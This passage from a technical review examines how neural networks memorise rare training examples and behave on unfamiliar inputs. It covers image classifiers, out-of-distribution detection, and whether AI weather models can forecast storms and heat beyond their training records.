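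The argument also assumes that the learner can't work out the label of a rare sub-type from the rest of the data. How often this holds for real images has to be tested. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. Some indirect support comes from differentially private training, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, which vary much more. Private training changes more than memorisation, though, so less memorisation may not explain the whole loss.

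### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in 2020 by removing training images. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had an estimated memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, but the gap is fairly small, and the overall drop can't show whether each image helped with its own sub-type.

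The researchers looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised the model's chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but only 35 among handwritten digits, which vary little. Most of the affected test images depended this strongly on only one training image.

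They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is direct evidence that anchoring can be useful, because the removed images helped the model classify test images that looked like them and had very little effect on the rest.

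Some of the effect is an artefact of how people collected the data. Image pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed separate but visually similar scenes.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of the images, and retrained only the final layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the entire network. Training on the full dataset had already placed odd images close to ordinary images of the same class, so the retrained final layer could label them correctly without having seen them. The network had therefore memorised these images largely by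 changing which images it represented as similar.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new inputs that combine their features.

### Memorised exceptions can preserve a misleading cue

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, describe a case where remembering exceptions does harm. A classifier must tell cows from camels, and 90% of its training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand. In the test pictures, each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds. Their artificial version reduces each picture to a number for the animal, a number for the background, and a set of random numbers unique to the picture, which stand for irrelevant pixels. They scale up the background number so the network learns it faster.

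Without the random numbers, the network first learns to classify by background, which gets the 90% right. Correcting the remaining errors then requires it to use the animal, and it ends up classifying new pictures correctly too. With the random numbers, the network can recognise each exception individually. Its training error falls to zero while it still relies on the background, so there are no errors left to make it learn the animal. A new cow on sand comes with random numbers that weren't in the training data, and the network classifies it as a camel. Since the background is uninformative in the new pictures, the network is right about half the time on them.

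Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with unlimited data. If the pictures contain enough unique detail and the background is quick enough to learn, the classifier's predictions on new pictures almost always follow the background, even if the background matched the label in only slightly more than half of the training pictures.

Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, makes the background less useful to learn. Two auxiliary networks each train on a random half of the data and predict labels for the other half. These predictions can't draw on memorised exceptions, so they mostly reflect the easy cue. After a calibration step, the logarithms of the predicted probabilities are added to the main network's class scores during training.

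Suppose the auxiliary prediction for a cow on grass is 90% cow. The combined probability is then 90% before the main network has learned anything, so this picture does little to change the network's weights. A cow on sand starts at 10%, and the main network must favour "cow" by 4.4 in its own scores to bring the combined probability up to 90%. Learning what a cow looks like helps with both pictures, while learning the background would make the cow on sand harder to classify.

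The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the model classifies worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The table gives this accuracy in percent for methods that had no labels for the cue, even for choosing the final model. Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity faces) are image datasets, and the other two are text datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
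|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Memorisation-aware training | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

The gains over standard training are very large for images and modest for text, but average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.4% to 92.3%. XRM with GroupDRO, an earlier method, also trains two networks on halves of the data, but uses their mistakes to guess each example's group. It does about as well on three datasets and better on the fourth. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions, however they are used.

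To check that the method had reduced memorisation, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much each Waterbirds training image affected the model's prediction for that same image. They used an approximation instead of retraining the model. Exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, had higher scores than typical images under standard training. Memorisation-aware training produced lower scores overall, with similar scores for both groups.

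Here memorisation fell and the worst-off group did much better, whereas Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation harms under-represented groups the most. Both can be true, because the effect depends on whether some general rule covers the exceptions. A waterbird on land still looks like a waterbird, so a network that learns to recognise the bird doesn't need to remember the picture. In Feldman's model, the rest of the data doesn't reveal the rare sub-type's label, so the network can learn it only from the rare examples themselves.

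Bayat and colleagues also trained a network to fit a curve to noisy data, again with random numbers attached to each training point. When these numbers were very weak, the network learned the true curve and used them only to absorb the noise, so it predicted well on new inputs. When they were ten times stronger, the network relied on them so much that it learned the curve only partly. Without the random numbers, it could fit the noise only by bending its own curve through every point, and its predictions were the worst of the three.

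### Memorisation in images of tissue

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation in scientific images. The researchers trained networks to detect tumours in small tiles of prostate tissue, using either colour images of stained tissue or infrared images of the same sections. The infrared images have ten bands, which carry chemical information. On new patients, the infrared networks reached 76.4% and the stained-tissue networks 83.9%. When a separate network converted the infrared images into artificial stained ones, classifiers trained on those reached 83.2%, so missing information does not explain the gap.

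Oh and colleagues ranked the training tiles by difficulty and retrained the networks without the hardest 5%, which takes less compute than leaving out each tile in turn. The stained-tissue networks memorised 4.9 percentage points more of the hard tiles than the infrared networks did, and their test accuracy was fairly stable without those tiles. The infrared networks' test accuracy rose by 2.4 points. Oh and colleagues take this to mean that the infrared networks had used the hard tiles to learn misleading patterns shared by many images, which is more harmful than memorising individual images. The evidence for this is rather weak, because difficulty is only a proxy for memorisation and the uncertainty on the infrared networks' accuracy was about five points either way.

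In a more convincing experiment, they averaged each infrared tile into a single spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Networks given the full detail were about five points more accurate on their training data than networks given the averaged spectra, so whatever they learned about spatial structure helped almost only with tiles they had already seen. For stained tissue, the same averaging lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

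This resembles the cows and camels example, except that the easy cue, the average spectrum, is real evidence of a tumour. It classifies most tiles correctly, so a model gains little in training by also learning the structure of the tissue. That may be why general-purpose remedies for misleading cues helped only partly. The best of those tested, which trains a second time with more weight on the first model's mistakes, gained 4 points, while combining the infrared images with the artificial stained ones gained 8.3.

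### Which label an unseen class gets

An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how often such a classifier gives an image from an unseen class the label of its nearest training image, a share they call nearest category generalisation. Because none of the available labels is correct for these images, the copying baseline is used here to describe the network's behaviour rather than to judge its accuracy.

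The researchers left one class out of the training data, such as all the 9s in a set of handwritten digits, and then showed the network the missing class. They repeated this with each of the ten digits and with three classes from each photograph collection. In some experiments, they measured the straight-line distance between the images' pixel values. In others, a separate network first converted each image into a learned representation, and they measured the distance between those representations.

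They also compared standard training with adversarially robust training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for a training image and every altered version of it within a small fixed radius. The table shows one version of robust training and the share that guessing uniformly at random among the remaining classes would give.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
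|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 11% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| Standard training, pixels | 49% | 24% | 18% | 4% |
| Robust training, pixels | 59% | 34% | 29% | 4% |
| Standard training, representation | 50% | 82% | 66% | 12% |
| Robust training, representation | 58% | 82% | 72% | 16% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and the CIFAR-100 results use its 20 broader categories. All the shares are higher than guessing evenly would give, but they vary a lot between classes. For standard networks and pixel distance, the share was 76% when the missing digit was 4 and 27% when it was 1, perhaps because 4s look like 9s.

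Guessing evenly among the known classes is also too easy a baseline to beat. Suppose a network labels 70% of unseen 4s as 9s, and 70% of unseen 4s have a 9 as their nearest training image. The two would agree on about half the images (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) even if they were independent. The network may have learned that 4s in general resemble 9s, without any individual training image mattering much. The 82% for CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence still, because the representation comes from a network trained to separate the known classes, which makes it easier for a classifier and a nearest-neighbour search to agree.

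The effect of robust training is harder to explain away, and it was consistent across nearly all the missing classes. The unseen images generally lay outside the radius where training had enforced a constant answer. For 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of unseen images were as close to their nearest training image as the closest altered image that changed the network's answer. Training the network to keep its answer constant near the training images had apparently changed its answers much further away. It also made the networks less accurate on the classes they knew. With aeroplanes missing from CIFAR-10, robust training raised agreement with the nearest image from 36% to 52% but lowered ordinary test accuracy from 90% to 66%.

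Anchoring of this kind mostly helps with corrupted pictures of known classes, because noise or blur doesn't change the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested 255 combinations of dataset, corruption and severity, and in all of them the network's prediction matched the label of the nearest training image more often than chance. The network was also more likely to be correct when the two matched.

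### Drift towards an average answer

On unfamiliar inputs, a neural network's predictions often drift towards a constant, whereas they would stay as varied as on ordinary inputs if the network always relied on its nearest training examples. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* finds that this constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that gives the lowest average training loss when used for every input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this is a probability of 10% for each class. For a network trained on squared error, it is the average of all the training outputs, which is cruder than the conditional mean because it doesn't depend on the input.

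The researchers trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on altered data, such as noisy photographs or sketches of the same kinds of object. They measured how unfamiliar the altered data were by how easily a small classifier could distinguish them from the training data. The more unfamiliar the data, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant answer. This held for several loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

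Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, called the bias. Trained weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training data vary, and unfamiliar inputs have less of their activity in those directions. Their signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output, which explains why the output approaches a constant. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. Smaller outputs alone would not explain all the results, because networks that predicted their own uncertainty predicted more of it on unfamiliar inputs.

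Falling back on a constant answer can be useful if that answer is safe. In one experiment, the network estimated the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. Networks trained this way tended to decline more often on unfamiliar inputs, even though they had seen none in training.

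Anchoring pulls a prediction towards the outputs of similar training examples, so it differs from a drift towards the average of all the training outputs. But the two can occur together. If a network's probability for "cat" falls from 90% to 20% and the other nine classes split the rest evenly, its output is much closer to the overall average, but it still labels the image a cat. Yang and colleagues looked only at the top label, whereas the drift affects all the probabilities.

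Whether the features or the constants dominate the prediction probably depends on how much the input shares with the training data. An unseen class that closely resembles a known one strongly activates the same features, so the known class gets a high score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity trap. Heavy noise or an unusual drawing style destroys the features, so the constants dominate. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that colour images further from the training data in pixel distance were less likely to get the nearest image's label, although the trend was less apparent when distance was measured in the learned representation and unclear for handwritten digits.

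The drift did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. It also can't occur in every direction for a plain ReLU network, because the network's class scores eventually change linearly as an input is scaled up. If the scores change at different rates, they move apart and the confidence rises towards 100%. Photographs can't be scaled up very far, because pixel values have a maximum.

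### Why confidence is a poor warning

Low confidence only partly identifies unfamiliar inputs, and *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation. A classifier's score for a class, called the logit, is a weighted sum of learned features. A new kind of object usually activates fewer of these features, so the logits fall. According to this hypothesis, detectors that use these scores respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones, which the network may not be able to represent.

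Converting logits to confidence hides part of the signal that an object is unfamiliar. Suppose a known object gets logits of 8, 2 and 1 for three classes. The softmax, the usual way to convert logits to probabilities, gives the top class 99.7%. If a new object activates every feature half as strongly, its logits are 4, 1 and 0.5. The largest logit has halved, but the top class still gets 93%.

To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each photograph to find which features depended on it. In the image of an unseen class with the lowest top logit, missing features that normally count in favour of the predicted class accounted for 6.2 points of the drop of about 7.5. Across all 857 images of unseen classes, missing features accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's novelty scores.

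They also tested predictions of the hypothesis using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. If missing features make an image look unfamiliar, hiding a familiar object should have the same effect, and blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Learning more features should help, and training on 80 additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89 on CIFAR-100. The hypothesis also implies that a detector will miss a new object pictured with a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the expected features.

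A third prediction was that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest known class. It did so easily in their tests, scoring 0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Two tests from 2026 favour distance. *RSAJEV* (2026) trained a classifier on 14 kinds of remote-sensing scene and tested it on seven new ones. The classifier's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.76, and distances in its representation did better. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) withheld one class from a network trained on readings from an electronic nose, a sensor array that identifies airborne chemicals. The network was almost fully confident on the withheld class, with an AUROC of 0.57, whereas a method that adjusts the scores by distance to the known classes reached 0.93.

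Neither confidence nor distance is reliably better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither measures the right thing. Confidence reflects how sure the model is about which known class to choose, so it can be low for an ambiguous picture of a familiar object and high for something new. Distance reflects whether an input's features are unusual, but a network learns only features that help to separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

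The same weakness appears with the tissue images. Oh and colleagues compared 11 ways of estimating when a network can't reliably classify an input, and all of them worked worse for the infrared networks. Unfamiliar cases often differ in tissue structure, which those networks had barely learned to represent, so the networks were systematically overconfident.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *COSTARR*, because the network has information that its final layer discards. To compute the score for one class, called its logit, this layer multiplies many features by weights close to zero, because those features matter only for other classes. A new object may activate them in unexpected ways without changing the score. Their detector therefore compares the features with the average for the predicted class, both before and after this multiplication, and combines the result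 with the logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently put in that class, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. The detector's scores for them were 0.65 and 0.37. The detector also outperformed earlier ones across five networks and several collections of unknown images.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because a network trained on 1,000 classes has many more features to compare than one trained on three. But the limit remains at that scale. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet networks to separate known from unknown images. They gave it labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have, and it still made errors on the harder collections.

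## AI weather models and storms or heat beyond the record

An AI weather model learns to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Its training examples are pairs of past states, usually six hours apart, each giving quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure on a global grid. To forecast five days ahead, the model makes a six-hour forecast, uses it as the next input, and repeats this for twenty steps in total.

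A physics-based model instead calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture, which apply to a record storm as much as to an ordinary one. Physics-based models are far slower, but AI models still depend on them. AI models learn mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that they also generally get their starting conditions from physics-based systems.

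### Removing the strong tropical storms

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet for their cyclone experiment, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

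They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In a quarter of the training states, the pressure fell below about 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics, roughly a storm of Category 3 or above. In 5% it fell below 970 hPa, which they treated as Category 5. ERA5 understates the strength of storms, so these cutoffs apply only within that dataset.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
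|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strengthening, but somewhat too weak |
| Random cut | A quarter of the states, none with a strong tropical storm | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong tropical storms | Every state below 988 hPa in the tropics, also a quarter | Strengthening that stalls, or weakening |
| None in the Western Pacific | About half as many states | Strengthening in that ocean, usually less than with the full data |
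| None in the North Atlantic | About a tenth as many states | Strengthening in that ocean, usually less than with the full data |

The test storms were the 20 that reached Category 5 in ERA5 between 2018 and 2023. Every network made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions, so the networks trained on each training set together made 5,100 forecasts from a given stage of the storms' growth.

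Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. The networks trained with strong storms forecast this about a day late, and in almost all their forecasts Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

Across the 20 storms, the error depended on when the forecast began. If it began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms forecast the first day's strengthening fairly well, but then the strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If it began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, they forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. These networks predicted the storms' paths about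 as well as the networks trained on the full data, and they were just as good on weaker storms.

The way the researchers removed the storms probably contributed to the stalling. Part of the training used two future time steps, so they also removed the two states before each strong one. This left no examples in which a tropical storm strengthened past 988 hPa within the next 12 hours. A network that learned accurately from these examples would predict that a storm at 990 hPa would stop strengthening. This is a case of anchoring, because the new storm resembles many earlier ones and all of those stalled. Natural weather records have a milder form of the same gap, since they contain no examples of a storm strengthening beyond the record.

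Sun and colleagues also considered whether the networks failed because they had learned too little physics. In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the pressure difference between centre and edge approximately determines the speed of the circling wind. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts violated this relation by similar amounts whether or not the networks had trained on strong storms. The violation therefore can't explain why only the networks trained without strong storms failed, and enforcing the relation might not fix the problem.

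### Why strong mid-latitude storms did not help

All of these networks were trained on pressures below 988 hPa, because even the data without strong tropical storms contained plenty of mid-latitude storms with pressures that low. If the networks had matched storms by pressure alone, these mid-latitude storms should have helped.

However, tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, whereas mid-latitude storms get theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air. Their winds also have different patterns, with a tropical cyclone's strongest winds close to its centre. In the tropics, wind speed rises markedly as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, while in the mid-latitudes very low pressure often occurs with light winds. The network takes in the whole state of the atmosphere, so its inputs for the two storms are quite different even when their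 central pressure is the same.

The networks trained without strong storms in one ocean provide some evidence for this explanation. Their training data still included strong tropical cyclones from elsewhere, and they forecast strengthening for every test storm in the ocean with the missing data. Many of these forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the full networks. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The remaining gap may simply be due to having fewer strong storms to learn from.

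The storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024 dropped 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. The storm produced about twice the highest rainfall for the region in the AI models' training data. Yet Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that the AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. They propose that GraphCast learned from similar storms in other regions of its training data, an effect they call translocation. They found no evidence that the model could extrapolate to events stronger than any in its global data.

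A local record is therefore weak evidence that an event is new to a global model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also makes this point. But the explanation for Dubai relies on the resemblance between storms, and confirming it would require removing the similar storms from the training data and retraining the model, as in the cyclone experiment.

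A removal test on a different kind of model was more encouraging. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates the rainfall of a whole storm. Its developers withheld from training the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm from that storm's initial rainfall, and many of them fell within the withheld range of duration and peak intensity.

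StormGen's task was easier than the one FourCastNet failed. The developers instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that the storm would grow. The withheld region was also defined by a combination of two quantities, so a storm could fall inside it even if its peak intensity had appeared in the training data. Still, the result shows that a model trained without the most extreme cases can produce outputs outside the range of its training data.

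### A benchmark of broken records

Removal tests are expensive, and so far they cover few kinds of weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead looked for cases where real weather had gone beyond the past. For each grid cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

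$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\,\in\,1979\text{–}2017,\;t\,\in\,m} x_{s,t}$$

Any higher temperature in that cell and month during a test year counts as a broken record. Cold and wind records are defined in the same way. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 broken heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are counts of grid cells at particular times, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

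One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted fewer records than occurred, and their temperature forecasts were too low in record heat and too high in record cold.

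The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues call this an implicit soft cap, as if the forecasts could not rise much above the most extreme local value in the training data. They conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and they expect AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same data.

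### Why a good forecast can look capped

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that much of this pattern could come from how the AI models were trained. Such models generally learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

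Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 30 °C with probability 0.7 and 40 °C with probability 0.3. The conditional mean is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 33 °C. A forecast of 33 °C has an expected squared error of 21, compared with 30 for a forecast of 30 °C and 70 for a forecast of 40 °C. A model that minimizes expected squared error will therefore forecast 33 °C, even if it has learned the probabilities correctly. If the local record is 38 °C, the model won't forecast a broken record, although there is a 30% chance of one.

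The errors also look biased if we consider only the days when the record is broken. The forecast is 7 °C too low on those days and 3 °C too high on the others. These errors average to zero over all days, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3, but a benchmark of broken records includes only the days when the forecast is too low.

Selection can even produce the growing error. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a bell curve centred on 35 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the model correctly forecasts 35 °C.

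| Days included | Average temperature on those days | Shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 37 °C | 38.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 39 °C | 39.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 41.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly even though this forecast has no cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond the record* that a forecast equal to the exact conditional mean always underpredicts outcomes above a threshold on average, and that raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall.

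An error caused by averaging over possible outcomes is not anchoring, since even a model that knew the probabilities perfectly would make it. HRES is a single simulation of one possible future, so it may overshoot or undershoot but doesn't average. When Wessel and colleagues compared it with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, HRES forecast the higher temperature for more than 80% of heat records. Averaging therefore mutes extremes in physics-based forecasts as well.

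In the benchmark, the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times. This fits the explanation less well, because the possible futures have had little time to diverge by then.

Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models with ERA5 but compared HRES with ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere that HRES starts from. This is common practice, but they had chosen the records because the ERA5 values were extreme. They therefore scored the AI models against those extreme values and HRES against values from the operational analysis, which were often less extreme.

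Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and judged all the models against the same data. The table shows root-mean-square errors for forecasts two days ahead on records chosen from ERA5, in °C for heat and metres per second for wind.

| Records and reference data | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
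| Heat, against the operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, against ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, against the operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Which kind of model forecasts heat better depends on whether the forecasts are compared with ERA5 or with the operational analysis. HRES has the smaller error for wind against both. But in cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a wind record, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5, and the results against the operational analysis were mixed. HRES's advantage on wind therefore depends partly on selecting cases by their outcome, as expected under the conditional mean explanation.

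Zhang and colleagues had also run their test with the operational analysis as the reference for every model, and HRES still did better. However, the operational version of GraphCast in that test had been trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year and its record events. It still showed the same pattern of underprediction. For that model at least, the underprediction can't be a failure to extrapolate to unseen events.

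### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test is whether a model assigns a realistic probability to a record-breaking event before it happens. This requires a probabilistic model, which produces an ensemble of possible futures.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind the forecasting system WeatherNext 2. It consists of four separately trained networks, and random numbers fed into their layers give a different forecast each time. During training, the model makes two forecasts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for each actual outcome $y$, and learns to minimise

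$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

The first part penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. Lower scores are better. In the example with 30 °C and 40 °C, a model that always forecasts 33 °C scores 4.2 on average, while one that forecasts 30 °C seven times in ten and 40 °C three times in ten scores 2.1. Training on this score therefore favours showing both possible futures over averaging them.

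Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included that ensemble with a simple statistical correction. WeatherGen is the operational version of DeepMind's earlier model GenCast. The researchers counted a record as missed if the actual temperature was above every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Heat records missed | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed for each one forecast |
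|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The ranges cover lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the other columns are for three days ahead. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so it penalises false alarms as well as misses. An ensemble can miss few records simply by forecasting too many, as the corrected physics-based ensemble did.

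The AI models also did better than the physics-based model at 5,778 weather stations, although both kinds of model did much worse there. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records, and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. Results were mixed when the forecasts were compared with ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues trust the operational analysis more than ERA5 because it is newer and has a higher resolution.

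### Whether the records were new to the models

Some records in this comparison may have been within the range of the AI models' training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records using temperatures from 1979 to 2017, but tested the models on 2022. The version of WeatherNext 2 in the test was trained on data through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Alet and colleagues report that GenCast's forecasts for each year come from a model fine-tuned on data up to the start of that year. A temperature in July 2022 could therefore break the 1979–2017 record without exceeding a 2019 temperature for the same place in the training data. DeepMind also used 2022 data to check its design choices while developing WeatherNext 2, which may have given that model a slight advantage.

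Wessel and colleagues show that AI models can forecast rare heat well, but acknowledge that their results don't rule out limits on forecasting heat more extreme than any in the training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues largely close this gap by using records from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three smaller AI ensembles on 2022, a year none of the four had trained on. Their score covers both the probability and the size of a broken record, and it counts false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and 34–41% better on cold. At ten days ahead, their advantage shrank to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold.

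If the models' forecasts were capped near the old record, they should get worse as the threshold rises further above it. When the researchers raised the threshold by two standard deviations of the yearly maximum for that place and month, the AI ensembles' advantage on heat two days ahead grew to 55–62%. But only 28 combinations of grid cell and time were that hot, and most of the improvement came from assigning lower probabilities to records that didn't occur. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it happened. In those 28 cases, when the heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

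The results for record cold are stronger evidence against a general cap. There were 203 cases that far below the old record, and all four AI ensembles forecast them better than the physics-based ensemble did. WeatherNext 2's error on this part of the score was roughly half that of the physics-based ensemble. Many of these cases are neighbouring cells in the same cold spell, so they are not independent.

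Three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based one on wind records two days ahead, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. At the higher threshold and ten days ahead, only one of the four still scored better than the physics-based one.

The results also depend on the choice of reference data. The old records came from ERA5, and three of the four AI models had learned only from ERA5, so the physics-based ensemble may have scored worse because its typical temperatures differ slightly from ERA5's. When the researchers judged the forecasts against the operational analysis instead, those three models were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat just beyond the old record, but mostly better on heat further beyond it.

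### Which findings survive

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi issue forecasts that are too mild on record days, which matters to anyone who uses a single forecast as a warning. The evidence that AI models have a structural cap on heat is weaker. Selection can produce the growing error without a cap, the comparison with HRES depends on the reference data, and newer models often give useful probabilities for events beyond local records. Doubts remain about wind forecasts, especially for the most extreme cases at long lead times.

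Averaging affects the cyclone experiment much less. FourCastNet also gives a single forecast, and averaging may explain why even the networks trained on the full data made storms somewhat too weak. But only the networks trained without any strong tropical storms forecast that a Category 5 storm would stall or weaken. All 25 networks otherwise trained in the same way, so this difference came from the missing examples, not from averaging alone.

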